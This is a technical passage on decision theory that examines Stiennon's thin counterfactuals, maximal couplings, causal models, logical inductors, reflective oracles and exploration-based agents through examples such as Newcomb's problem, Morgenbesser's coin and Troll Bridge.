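which brings the figure down to 6.3 bits. Li also shows that there is little left to gain. For large I, the best bound in the paper approaches I + log₂ I + 0.08, and no bound that depends only on I can have a smaller constant. A general version of the clock construction also comes within 1.44 bits of the best Y for every A and X.

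For an agent with two actions, these bounds add no information, because H(A) is at most 1 bit and the bounds are always at least 2. The construction still works. In the Newcomb example, it gives a box that is full either way with probability 0.10, full only if the agent one-boxes with probability 0.89, and empty either way with probability 0.01. Stiennon's procedure gives the same variable under the alternative choice in step 2.

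If the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, then H(X|Y) in bits equals the probability that Y leaves the contents of the box dependent on the act. H(X|Y) is 0.89 bits for this variable and 0.91 for the one with the lowest entropy, and it can't be lower than I(A;X), which is 0.72. Minimizing H(X|Y) and minimizing the variable's entropy therefore favour different variables even in a problem with two acts and one box.

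## Why many independent variables exist and which to hold fixed

Even a coin toss has two variables that are independent of your guess, and holding each one fixed gives a different answer about what would have happened if you had guessed differently. In *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, Stiennon imagines that you guess heads and the coin lands tails. We naturally assume that the coin would still have landed tails if you had guessed tails. The coin, C, is independent of the guess, A, so we can change A and keep C the same.

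Let D be the statement that the guess and the coin differ, written A XOR C ("exclusive or"). Because the coin is fair, D is true half the time whichever side you guess, so D is independent of the guess too. On this toss D is true. If we change the guess to tails and keep D true, the coin has to land heads, so a different guess would have changed the coin.

Stiennon rightly calls that conclusion silly, because we know that a guess doesn't affect the coin. But we can't learn this from the probabilities. If you guess heads half the time, the four combinations of A and C each have probability one quarter, and so do the four combinations of A and D.

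| What happened | If you had guessed tails, with C fixed | If you had guessed tails, with D fixed |
|---|---|---|
| You guess heads, coin lands heads (win) | Coin lands heads (lose) | Coin lands tails (win) |
| You guess heads, coin lands tails (lose) | Coin lands tails (win) | Coin lands heads (lose) |

Both columns contain one win and one loss, so guessing tails wins half the time whichever variable is held fixed. The choice of variable affects only who would have won. With C fixed, switching to tails helps exactly the people who lost, while with D fixed it helps nobody, because the losers would have lost anyway.

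The same holds for any problem, because the unbiasedness proof applies to every Y that is independent of A, so the estimates for an action average to E[U | A=a]. Each average involves only one action, so it doesn't depend on how Y pairs what happens under one action with what happens under another. The probability that switching would have helped does depend on this pairing. So does the value of learning Y before choosing, since someone who knew C could win every time and someone who knew only D could not.

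### Three definitions of a thin counterfactual

Stiennon wanted a concept broad enough to include both answers about the coin, and called it a *thin counterfactual*. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* defines it in three ways, each more general than the last.

The simplest definition assumes that C is independent of A and that all its values are equally likely. A thin counterfactual is then a choice of permutation φₐ for each action a, where a permutation is a reordering of the values of C. The quantity to hold fixed is the reordered value. If the agent took action a and observed c, then under action b it would have observed

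φ_b⁻¹( φₐ(c) ).

We hold the coin fixed by leaving its two sides in place for both guesses, and we hold D fixed by swapping them for only one guess. The number of possibilities grows quickly: with two actions and a fair six-sided die, there are 720 ways to match the faces under one action with the faces under the other.

The next definition drops the assumption of equal probabilities and allows the observed variable X to depend on the action. It starts from the joint distribution of A and X. A thin counterfactual is a variable Y, independent of A, together with an isomorphism

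A × Y ≈ A × X

that leaves the action unchanged. In plain words, for each action, every value of Y matches exactly one value of X that has the same probability. If a Newcomb predictor is right 99% of the time about both acts, "the prediction is correct" qualifies. It has probability 0.99 and matches a full box under one-boxing and an empty box under two-boxing. But for the predictor that fills the box with probability 0.99 if the agent one-boxes and 0.10 if it two-boxes, no variable qualifies, because no single list of probabilities fits both acts.

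The most general definition covers this predictor as well. It starts from a *probability kernel* κ(x|a), which is a rule that gives a distribution over X for each action. A thin counterfactual is a variable Y with probabilities P(y) and a second kernel λ(x|a,y) such that

Σ P(y) · λ(x|a,y) = κ(x|a), summed over the values y.

The three-valued variables built for this predictor in the previous section satisfy the definition, with every λ equal to 0 or 1. The definition also allows some randomness to remain once Y and the action are known. In the extreme case, Y has only one value and λ equals κ. In the coin example, this amounts to tossing the coin again, so if you had guessed tails, it would have landed heads with probability one half.

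A *thick counterfactual* is a concept we use to determine which thin counterfactual is right. Stiennon's example is Pearl's theory of causation, under which we hold the coin fixed.

### The flaw in the original criterion

In a comment on *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, Stiennon wrote that the post's theorem and examples work only if Y maximises I(X;Y), the information that Y alone gives about X. The post had proposed maximising I(X;Y|A) instead. To see the difference, let X be the coin and suppose you guess heads half the time.

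| Variable | I(X;Y given A) | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Y = C, the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Y = D, whether guess and coin differ | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Someone who knows your guess can work out the coin from D, so D scores as highly as the coin itself on the original criterion. Someone who doesn't know your guess learns I(C;D) = 1 − H(A) bits about the coin from D. This is zero if you are equally likely to guess heads or tails, and it stays below 1 as long as your guess is uncertain. If you guess heads 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, because an observer who hears that you were wrong can infer that the coin probably landed tails.

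The flaw undoes the result the variable was meant to give. In Stiennon's version of Agent Simulates Predictor with a bonus, the best plan is to two-box when the bonus applies and one-box when it doesn't. At stage k, the bonus applies with probability 1/2, independently of the act that exploration picks, and conditioning on the bonus gives the right choices. But suppose exploration picks each act half the time, and let Y be whether the act fits the plan. Y is also independent of the act, and together with the act it determines whether the bonus applies, so Y scores as well as the bonus under the original criterion.

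An agent that follows the plan knows that its act fits the plan. On a round without the bonus, it values one-boxing at 500,000. To value two-boxing, it supposes at stage k that it two-boxes and that this fits the plan, which means the bonus applies. Two-boxing then seems worth 1,001,000, so the agent two-boxes and departs from the plan. The step-by-step construction doesn't prevent this mistake, because all four entries in its table are one half and the agent can pair them either way.

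### What the corrected criterion selects

With two actions, maximising I(X;Y) has a simple meaning. We can assume that A and Y together determine X, because dividing the values of Y until they do never lowers I(X;Y). Each value of Y then specifies one value of X for each action. If the two are the same, Y reveals X. If they are different, someone who knows Y is as uncertain about X as about the action, and since Y gives no information about the action, that uncertainty is H(A). Therefore

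I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(A) · P(changing the action would change X).

H(X) and H(A) do not depend on the choice of Y, so the best Y is the one under which changing the action changes X as rarely as possible.

Independence limits how rare this can be. The probability that X takes the value x under both actions is at most the smaller of P(x|a) and P(x|b), so

P(X is the same under both actions) ≤ Σ min( P(x|a), P(x|b) ), summed over the values x.

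We can always reach this limit. For each x, we give the smaller of the two probabilities to the case "x under either action", and then pair up the remaining probability. Probabilists call the result a *maximal coupling*.

For the coin, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the guess never changes the coin under a maximal coupling. In the traffic example, light, moderate and heavy traffic have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if the agent takes route a, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if it takes route b. The limit is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the choice of route changes the traffic on 30% of mornings under a maximal coupling. The variable that swaps light and heavy traffic, which scored the full 1.49 bits on the original criterion, implies that the choice changes the traffic on 70% of mornings. If the agent takes each route half the time, I(X;Y) is 1.28 bits for the maximal coupling and 0.88 bits for the swap,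 which by itself reveals only whether the traffic is moderate.

For the Newcomb predictor with unequal accuracy, the criterion replaces the variable that the greedy construction finds.

| Contents of the opaque box | Greedy construction | Maximal coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Full whichever act the agent chooses | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Empty whichever act the agent chooses | 0 | 0.01 |
| Full only if the agent one-boxes | 0.90 | 0.89 |
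| Full only if the agent two-boxes | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Total in which the act makes no difference** | **0.09** | **0.11** |

The maximal coupling removes the strange 1% of cases in which the predictor would be wrong whichever act the agent chose. It also comes slightly closer to the causal decision theorist's view that the act makes no difference to the contents. It can't come any closer, because with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.10 the contents must vary with the act in at least 89% of cases.

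Sometimes the criterion leaves the choice open. Suppose the delay is 0 or 5 minutes on route a and 10 or 15 minutes on route b, with the two delays on each route equally likely. Switching routes always changes the delay under every coupling, so all couplings get the same score. The criterion therefore doesn't determine whether a morning with no delay on route a would have had a delay of 10 or 15 minutes on route b. With three or more actions, the score also depends on how likely the agent is to take each action, so the best Y can change as the agent deliberates.

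### How much depends on the choice of X

Stiennon's comment adds a second caveat, that the choice of X "is doing a lot of work" and that making X rich enough is not sufficient, although the original post assumed it was. The coin example again shows the problem, now with the corrected criterion and a guess that is heads half the time.

| What X records | I(X;Y) for Y = C | I(X;Y) for Y = D |
|---|---|---|
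| The coin | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether the guess is right | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The guess and the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The criterion holds the coin fixed if X is the coin, but it holds winning or losing fixed if X records whether the guess is right. In the second case, a person who lost would conclude that no guess could have won. An agent that used its own utility as X would make the same mistake whenever its utility depended only on whether it won.

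The criterion cannot rank the possible Ys if X is the most detailed record, which includes both the guess and the coin. This X changes whenever the action changes, so the probability in the formula above is 1 for every Y. The agent's designer therefore has to include the coin in X and leave out the guess and the winnings, which requires already knowing what the guess affects.

### Morgenbesser's coin

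The same pair of variables appears in a philosophical puzzle due to Sidney Morgenbesser. While an indeterministic coin is in the air, a gambler called Lucky bets heads. The coin lands tails and Lucky loses. It seems true that if he had bet tails, he would have won.

On David Lewis's theory, such a claim is true if Lucky wins in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which he bets tails. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, argues that Lewis's way of measuring similarity does not make the claim true. In one world where Lucky bets tails, the coin lands as it actually did and he wins. In another, the coin lands differently and he loses, as he actually did. Each world matches ours in one respect, so neither is closer. Schaffer proposes counting only matches in things that are causally independent of the bet. The bet affects whether Lucky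 wins but not how the coin lands, so we hold the toss fixed.

Paul Noordhof suggested holding fixed whatever is *probabilistically* independent of the bet. Schaffer objected that Lucky has a 50% chance of winning whichever way he bets, so under this rule we would hold his loss fixed too. Noordhof replied in *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence* (2005) that winning does depend on what Lucky does, because he would have had no chance of winning if he had not bet at all. Noordhof also argued that once we hold the toss fixed at tails, whether Lucky wins depends entirely on his bet.

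These replies don't help an agent that knows only the probabilities. If we hold the loss fixed first, the toss depends on the bet, and we can't determine from the probabilities which to hold fixed first. Allowing Lucky not to bet excludes the variable "Lucky wins", but we can replace it with one that equals "Lucky wins" if he bets and "the coin lands heads" if he doesn't. That variable is true with probability one half whatever he does.

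Noordhof also found a difficulty for Schaffer. Fred takes his hat on 90% of rainy days and 50% of fine ones. Today it is raining and he takes it, but he hasn't noticed the rain, so the rain didn't cause him to take it. Fine weather would not definitely have caused him to leave it either. On Noordhof's reading of Schaffer's rule, taking the hat is causally independent of the rain, so we have to say that Fred would have taken it in fine weather. But he might well not have, since he takes it on only half of fine days.

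Schaffer's rule also uses causation to explain counterfactuals, while Lewis used counterfactuals to explain causation, so combining the two explanations is circular. Schaffer thinks this is harmless for philosophers, but it is a practical problem for an agent, which has to know what its action affects before it can work out what would happen if it took that action.

In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein questions the common verdict. Suppose the toss happens after the bet, and a photon decides it by passing at random through one of two slits. If we go back to just before the bet, change the bet and let events run again, the photon may take either slit, even though the bet has no influence on it. So Lucky might have won, but it isn't true that he would have. This is the thin counterfactual, in which the coin is tossed again. A reader of Stiennon's post made a related point about ordinary coins.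 If you speak your guess before the toss, the sound may disturb the coin slightly, so the chance that it would have landed heads is probably between 0 and 50%. If the coin has already landed when you guess, your guess can't affect the result.

### What causal models settle

Pearl answers counterfactual questions with a *structural causal model*. Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else that influences it. To find what would have happened under another action, we infer the noise from what did happen, change the action, and compute the outcome again with the same noise. If the action and the outcome share no hidden causes, the noise is independent of the action and, together with the action, determines the outcome, so it meets the conditions on Y.

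In the coin example, the model determines which variable to hold fixed. The guess does not appear in the coin's equation, so changing the guess leaves the coin fixed and changes D. The model is less helpful for this choice when the action affects X.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) describes an imaginary randomised drug trial. Patients receive doses between 0 and 10, and their health at dose t follows a bell curve with mean 10·sin(πt/14) and standard deviation 1. The mean is 7.82 at dose 4 and 9.75 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5. What would she have scored on dose 6?

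De Lara describes three structural models that agree with the trial at every dose. The first adds the same noise to the mean at each dose, so patients keep the same ranking across doses. The second reverses the sign of the noise above dose 5, so the patients who do worst at dose 4 do best at dose 6. The third makes the noise at nearby doses similar but not identical, with a correlation of 0.61 between doses 4 and 6.

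| Model | Alice's score at dose 6 | Patients who do worse at dose 6 than at dose 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking preserved | 6.93 | None |
| Ranking reversed | 12.57 | 17% |
| Noise partly shared | 8.04 on average, give or take 0.80 | 1.5% |

In all three models, moving everyone from dose 4 to dose 6 raises the average score by 1.93. A larger trial would estimate this increase more precisely, but it would not show which model is right, because no patient receives both doses on the same occasion.

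Experiments can still narrow the range of possible counterfactual probabilities. De Lara credits Alexander Balke and Pearl (1994) with using this kind of model to put bounds on them. For the unequal Newcomb predictor, the probability that the box is full only if the agent one-boxes must lie between 0.89 and 0.90. For the fair coin, the probabilities allow any chance from 0 to one half that the coin would match your guess whichever guess you made. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) proved that causal graphs and experiments leave some counterfactuals undetermined, except in a set of models of measure zero.

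Many useful counterfactuals are not in this position. De Lara contrasts the question of how much a treatment would help patients of a certain age with the question of how much it would have helped patients of that age *who had a certain outcome*. We can answer the first from ordinary data if they meet conditions such as the back-door criterion, but generally no experiment can answer the second. An agent that hears a weather forecast before choosing a route is asking the first kind of question, because its choice does not affect the weather. If an agent instead learns something that its action does affect, it needs a coupling to work out what another action would have brought.

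### The coupling as a convention

The statistician Philip Dawid concluded in 2000 that causal analysis should do without such quantities. Since no experiment can test a claim about what would have happened to Alice, he called these claims "metaphysical" and recommended studying only the effects of interventions. Following this advice makes little difference to an agent that has to rank its actions before learning anything, because every coupling then gives the same averages. The advice is more limiting when an agent wants to apply what it has learned under one action to another.

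Recent work accepts Dawid's premise but keeps the counterfactuals. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) points out that counterfactuals are needed to define harm, credit and some kinds of fairness. Whether a drug harmed a patient, for example, depends on how that patient would have done without it. De Lara calls the choice of coupling "arbitrary and unfalsifiable" and proposes making that choice openly and keeping it separate from everything that data can test.

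Using only testable information, the analyst first learns, for each dose, the increasing function that turns a standard bell curve into the observed distribution of outcomes. The analyst then chooses how strongly the noise at one dose correlates with the noise at another, and finally passes the correlated noise through the learned functions. Changing the correlation changes what the model implies about Alice but leaves every prediction about trials the same. De Lara complains that researchers often choose the correlation without noticing. For example, a model that adds noise to a mean assumes that patients keep the same ranking across doses, and verdicts about whether an algorithm treated someone fairly can depend on that assumption.

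Preserving rank is a natural convention when the outcome is a single number. When it consists of several numbers, De Lara and Ganassali show that at least three rules could reasonably be called rank-preserving, and that these rules can disagree even though they coincide in one dimension. The first generalises increasing functions to several dimensions, the second preserves a multivariate version of quantiles, and the third matches the components one at a time in a chosen order.

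*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), on models that predict the results of actions, gives an example similar to the coin. Suppose the outcome is a point in the plane, drawn from the same round bell curve whatever the action. One possible mechanism gives the same point under every action, and another rotates the point by an angle that depends on the action. A round bell curve looks the same after any rotation, so the two mechanisms make identical predictions for every action, but they differ in where a given point would have been under a different action. No criterion based only on the distribution of outcomes under each action can therefore identify the true counterfactual. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that observational data can determine counterfactuals in models without hidden common causes, but it has to assume that the true mechanism is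 monotone, a generalisation of "increasing" that excludes such rotations.

The impossibility result also applies to Stiennon's corrected criterion, because a maximal coupling for two actions depends only on P(x|a) and P(x|b). If an action does swap the coin or rotate the point, maximising I(X;Y) will give the wrong answer, and no amount of data on these probabilities will reveal the error. The criterion is appealing as a convention because it assumes that an action changes no more than the probabilities require, but it can't show that this assumption is true.

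### Why logical uncertainty has no agreed causal model

People usually use what they know about causes to choose between thin counterfactuals. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives the example of two people on a roof with no safety net below. The first says, "If you were to jump, you would die." The second replies that he has no death wish, so if he were to jump, there would be a net. Both can be right, because the first holds the missing net fixed and the second holds his wish to live fixed. For decisions, Gallow recommends the first reading, which holds fixed whatever the choice does not influence.

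Even this rule has a problem in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe together imply every choice. If you had chosen differently, one of them would have had to be different, yet your choice influences neither. Gallow illustrates the problem with a pair of bets adapted from Arif Ahmed. You are certain what the initial conditions were. Bet a pays $10 if you are right about them and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if you are right and $11 otherwise. You should obviously take bet a. But suppose the initial conditions would have been different if you had chosen differently. Then if you take a, you will think that b would have paid $11, and if you take b, you will think that a would have paid nothing, so causal decision theory recommends b. Gallow's own theory avoids this by holding both the laws and the initial conditions fixed, which requires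 revising the standard logic of counterfactuals.

An agent that is a deterministic computer program faces a mathematical version of this problem. Its action is the output of a known calculation, so a different action would require either a different program or different arithmetic. When the agent supposes that it two-boxes, it has to decide which other mathematical facts to hold fixed. The predictor's forecast may be one of the facts it has to consider, since the forecast is also the output of a calculation.

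For physical events, we learn what depends on what from experiments and from the order of events in time. Neither method works for mathematical facts, because they don't happen in time and nobody can randomise whether a theorem is true. Exploration makes the agent's own action unpredictable at stage k, so it can serve as a randomised trial, but a trial does not determine the coupling. The order in which the agent computes things is not a safe substitute for order in time. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent loses the $1,000,000 because it computes the forecast first and then holds it fixed.

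Another idea is to draw a graph with arrows from premises to conclusions instead of from causes to effects, but most theorems have many proofs, and the direction of an inference is often a matter of taste. We can deduce D from A and C, or just as easily deduce C from A and D. A logical inductor doesn't determine the direction, because it gives only a joint distribution over all three. Stiennon wrote in *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* that nobody had yet formalised a thick concept of counterfactuals for logical uncertainty.

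One reader of that post suggested ranking sentences by simplicity and holding the simpler ones fixed. That would favour the coin over D, since D is defined in terms of the guess and the coin. The reader conceded that the ranking is arbitrary, perhaps in the way that a choice of axioms is. In a language with a basic word for D and none for the coin, the coin would be defined as C = A XOR D, and the same rule would favour holding D fixed.

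## What happens when the agent acts on the variable

An agent estimates the value of its actions to choose between them. But once it uses Y to choose, its action depends on Y. The commuter who hears the forecast takes route a on dry days and route b on rainy ones, so the route depends on the weather.

The action is no longer independent of Y whenever Y affects the agent's choice. Suppose the action is a function of Y. Each action then has probability 0 or 1 given any value of Y. Independence requires these probabilities to be the same for every value of Y, so the agent would have to take the same action whatever the value of Y.

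Suppose exploration picks the commuter's route on 2% of mornings, choosing each route half the time, and the commuter otherwise takes the better route for the weather. Route a then averages 9.97 on the mornings when the commuter takes it, because nearly all of them are dry. On the mornings when exploration picks route a, it still averages 7.6. The estimates of 10 for dry days and 2 for rainy ones also average 7.6 when weighted by how common each kind of weather is. They are therefore unbiased for the expected utility given that exploration picks a, but no longer for E[U | A=a].

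When the agent's final choice depends on Y, independence has to hold elsewhere, either in beliefs from an earlier stage, when the action was still undecided, or between Y and the device that decides when the agent explores. Stiennon's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* used the earlier beliefs, and its replacement, published in September 2018, used the exploration device.

### The agent built on a logical inductor

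The agent in the original post uses its stage-n estimate for an action that it thinks it may well take. For any other action a, it goes back to the earlier stage k and uses

Σ Pₙ(Y=y) · Eₖ[U | A=a, Y=y, and the agent explores], summed over the values y.

Nothing the agent does at stage n can change what the inductor believed at stage k, so acting on Y doesn't disturb the independence.

Stiennon claimed that such an agent can do at least as well as any constant policy (one that always takes the same action), up to a shrinking margin of error. The claim covers payoffs that an efficient program can compute from the stage, the agent's action and the prices of predictors that stop before the agent does.

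The proof sketch supposes that b is the best constant action and that the inductor is confident the agent will take b. The agent can compute the predictors' prices, so its estimate for b is accurate. To estimate the utility of any other action, the agent supposes that exploration picks that action. Because stage k comes before the weakest predictor stops, every predictor would have foreseen this. The estimate therefore equals what the agent would get by always taking that action, which is no more than it would get by always taking b. The agent takes b, so the inductor's belief is true. To get an inductor with this belief, Stiennon adds a trader with a large budget that bids up the price of "the agent takes b". The trader keeps its money because it wins its bets.

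This argument shows that a suitable inductor exists, but it doesn't cover an inductor that starts out unsure what the agent will do. The theorem's benchmark is also low. In Agent Simulates Predictor with the bonus, always one-boxing yields 1,000,000, while the best plan averages 1,000,500. The theorem guarantees only 1,000,000, although the post introduced Y to make the better plan possible.

Stiennon described the agent as choosing a program at an early stage and running it later, except that it always chooses the same program. Someone also has to supply the agent with Y and a good value of k. Stiennon hoped that traders inside the inductor could eventually find Y themselves.

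A note at the top of the post now warns of major flaws. One is that the post uses the wrong mutual information. Another is that its proof sketch relies on the assumption that a rich enough X makes the estimates for the other actions accurate.

### Reflective oracles

The replacement doesn't need a logical inductor, but the agent still needs accurate beliefs about its own behaviour while it is deciding. Ordinary programs can't always have such beliefs, because a program that could predict its own output could then output something else. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a device that avoids this contradiction. Fallenstein and his colleagues wanted a foundation for game theory in which the other players are an ordinary part of an agent's environment.

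In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If that program always halts, the oracle answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. If the program might run forever, the oracle divides the probability of its never halting between the possible outputs.

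*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how randomising lets the oracle handle a program that tries to contradict it. The program asks whether it will output α with probability greater than one half, then outputs β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs α with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to randomise at that probability.

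A program can also use the oracle to find a probability by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. After ten questions, the range is about one thousandth wide.

Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that an ordinary program can produce approximations that eventually come as close as we like to the oracle's answers, but it can't compute how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players all use the same oracle. They consider it more sensible for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment, which is how Stiennon uses the oracle.

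### An estimate that forgets the observation

Stiennon's agent faces a problem with three variables besides its action and utility:

- E records exploration. With probability 1 − ε it equals "none", and the agent acts on its own estimates. Otherwise it forces one of the |A| available actions, each with probability ε/|A|. (E followed by square brackets still means an expectation.)
- S is a hidden state, equally likely to take any of its values and independent of E. Utility depends only on S and the action.
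- O is what the agent observes. Each value of O corresponds to exactly one combination of E and S, but the agent doesn't know the correspondence.

The agent also has a prior P, which gives the correct joint probabilities of E, O, A and U. These probabilities depend on what the agent does, and what the agent does depends on P. A reflective oracle lets both conditions hold at once.

For example, suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind a left door or a right door. The agent gets 1 if it opens the correct door and 0 otherwise, and ε is 0.02. The agent sees one of six signals.

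| Signal | Exploration | Prize | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Left | 0.49 |
| 2 | None | Right | 0.49 |
| 3 | Forces left | Left | 0.005 |
| 4 | Forces left | Right | 0.005 |
| 5 | Forces right | Left | 0.005 |
| 6 | Forces right | Right | 0.005 |

Because each signal occurs with only one value of E, the agent can work out the exploration column from its prior, but it isn't told what is in the prize column.

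An agent that ignores the signal can estimate the value of both doors from the rounds in which it explores, but it wins only half the time. An agent that chooses based on the signal can win more often, but if it always opens the left door after signal 1, then opening the right door after signal 1 has probability zero, and its estimate for the right door is undefined.

Stiennon's agent takes a middle course. Suppose it sees signal 1 and matches signals to states correctly.

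1. It infers from the signal that the prize is on the left.
2. It forgets the signal but keeps its belief about the prize. The possible signals are now 1, 3 and 5.
3. It supposes an action and averages the utility over the cases in which it takes that action.

If the agent supposes that it opens the left door, the signal was 1 or 3, and it gets 1 either way. If it supposes that it opens the right door, the signal was 5, because it never opens that door after signal 1. It then gets 0. So the agent opens the left door.

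Because E and S are independent, exploration forces each action with probability ε/|A| (here 0.01) in every state, so the estimate is always defined. If the agent remembers the signal, the estimate may be undefined, because the signal reveals E.

In general, let m be a proposed correspondence, so that m(e,s) is the observation for exploration value e and state s. After inferring the state s, the agent values action a at

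[ (ε/|A|) · E[U | O=m(a,s)] + w · E[U | O=m(none,s), A=a] ] / [ ε/|A| + w ],

where w = (1 − ε) · P(A=a | O=m(none,s)). The first term covers the cases in which exploration forces a, and the second covers those in which the agent chooses a itself. For an action that the agent never chooses in state s, w is zero, and the estimate comes entirely from exploration.

### How the agent chooses a thin counterfactual

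Each correspondence m is a thin counterfactual because it specifies which state to hold fixed while the action changes. Even the two-door problem has eight correspondences, since the agent could assign the states to each pair of signals in either order. A problem with ten states and two actions has about 5 × 10¹⁹.

The agent chooses the m with the highest prior expected utility. To calculate this utility, it finds the highest value of any action under m for each signal it might see when it isn't exploring. It then averages these maximum values over the signals and includes the utility it expects when exploring. This method requires no causal model, and it replaces the earlier criterion of maximising mutual information, which depended on a good choice of X.

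Suppose m reverses the states for both kinds of exploration, so that signal 1 goes with signals 4 and 6. After signal 1, the agent would then value the right door at 1, based on signal 6, and the left door at 0.99. If the agent has never opened the right door after signal 1, this m predicts a utility of 1 in every ordinary round, as the correct m does.

The tie disappears as soon as the agent acts on the wrong correspondence. If it opened the right door 1% of the times it saw signal 1, including those failures in the average would reduce the right door's value from 1 to 0.51. After that signal, the agent would then estimate a utility of at most 0.99 under the wrong m, but still 1 under the correct one. So the prior can be accurate only if the agent always breaks the tie in favour of the correct correspondence.

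The criterion doesn't determine counterfactuals that make no difference to the choice. Suppose the left door always yields a utility of 10, and the right door yields 2 in one state and 6 in the other. Swapping the two states for the right door changes the estimates for that door, but the agent opens the left door either way. The agent expects 10 under both correspondences, so it may be wrong about what the right door would have yielded.

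### How accurate the estimates are and how well the agent does

Stiennon proved a theorem about the accuracy of the estimate for the action that the agent takes. Suppose utility lies between −Umax and Umax, and the agent isn't exploring. Then, with probability at least 1 − √ε,

| estimate for a − E[U | A=a, S=s] | < 4 · Umax · √ε.

For ε = 0.0001 and Umax = 1, the error is below 0.04 with probability at least 0.99.

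The error comes from exploration cases that a wrong correspondence has assigned to the wrong state. These cases have little weight if the agent often takes a after observing o, so they matter only if it rarely does. The chance that the agent takes an action whose probability is √ε/|A| or less is at most √ε. For any more likely action, the exploration cases make up less than a fraction √ε of the average. Since they can differ from the correct value by at most 2·Umax, this argument gives a bound of 2·Umax·√ε, half the one in the theorem. The bound doesn't cover the estimates for actions the agent doesn't take.

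Another theorem states that the agent gets the best available utility,

E[U] = (ε/|A|) · Σ E[U | E=a] + (1 − ε) · E[ maxₐ E[U | A=a, S] ].

The first term is the utility from exploring, which no agent in this problem can improve. The second is the utility an agent would get if it knew the state and chose the best action. In the two-door example, the total is 0.02 · 0.5 + 0.98 · 1 = 0.99.

Under the correct correspondence, the agent is promised exactly the right-hand side. The agent chooses the correspondence with the largest promise, so it is promised at least that much. The proof then assumes that the agent receives exactly what it is promised. But the promise in each ordinary round is the estimate for the action taken, which can be slightly wrong, so the proof establishes equality only up to an error that depends on ε.

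The equality can fail. Suppose the prize behind the right door is worth 2 instead of 1, and consider a correspondence that swaps only signals 5 and 6. Its estimate for the right door is 2 after signal 1, because it uses the result of signal 6, and 1.98 after signal 2. If the agent never acts on these estimates, the predicted average for ordinary rounds is 1.99 under this correspondence and 1.5 under the correct one. The agent will therefore sometimes use the wrong correspondence and open the right door after signal 1, when the prize is on the left. The resulting failures lower the wrong correspondence's predicted average until the two correspondences tie. This happens when the agent makes the mistake after 0.98% of signal 1s, and it then averages 1.4951 in ordinary rounds instead of 1.5.

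The agent falls short of the best available utility by at most 2·Umax·ε overall, or 0.0002 when ε = 0.0001 and Umax = 1. This is because the error for each action, weighted by how often the agent takes it, averages at most 2·Umax·ε/(1 − ε) in ordinary rounds. The theorem therefore holds approximately when the exploration rate is small, but not as an exact equality.

### When exploration itself changes the outcome

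These results assume that utility depends only on the action and the state, so a forced action yields the same utility as a chosen one. Troll Bridge breaks this assumption. In the version described in *passing troll bridge*, the agent gets 1 for crossing the bridge and 0.5 for staying put. But if the agent crosses because it is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Stiennon's framework can't represent this problem, and Stiennon wrote that an agent adapted to it would be afraid to cross.

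The formula for the estimate shows why. Let q be the probability that the agent crosses when it isn't exploring, and let ε again be 0.02. The estimate for crossing is

0.98q / (0.01 + 0.98q).

If the agent never crosses by choice, q and the estimate are both 0, so the agent stays put and q remains 0. If it always crosses by choice, the estimate is 0.99 and it keeps crossing. Both behaviours are consistent with an accurate prior. By Stiennon's informal standard, an agent does well on a problem only if it does well in every such consistent outcome, so the outcome in which it never crosses counts as a failure.

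The problem can also arise without exploration. *Troll Bridge* gives a proof that stops an agent from crossing a bridge when a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses with inconsistent logic. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. It would do this only if it had also proved that crossing leads to a better result. Its logic then proves two different utilities for the same act, so the logic is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make that conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove the conclusion without assuming that such a proof exists, so it doesn't cross.

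It is less clear whether the same argument works against a logical inductor. *passing troll bridge* calls the proposed proof "sketchy" and reports that later discussion suggested the agent might cross. The argument requires the inductor to accept the harmful conclusion as soon as a proof appears. An ordinary inductor does, because traders could otherwise make a risk-free profit by betting on the proved sentence. An inductor that responds more loosely to proofs could avoid the conclusion.

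Stiennon suggested exploring at every stage of a logical inductor. If the troll punishes exploration at stage n, exploration at stage n − 1 could still succeed and provide data on crossing safely. Stiennon hadn't worked this out.

### Counterfactual mugging

The agent also fails a problem called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

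Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 · $10,000 − 0.5 · $100 = $4,950. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Stiennon's agent learns the state from its observation, compares its actions in that state and refuses to pay, which Stiennon considers a defect.

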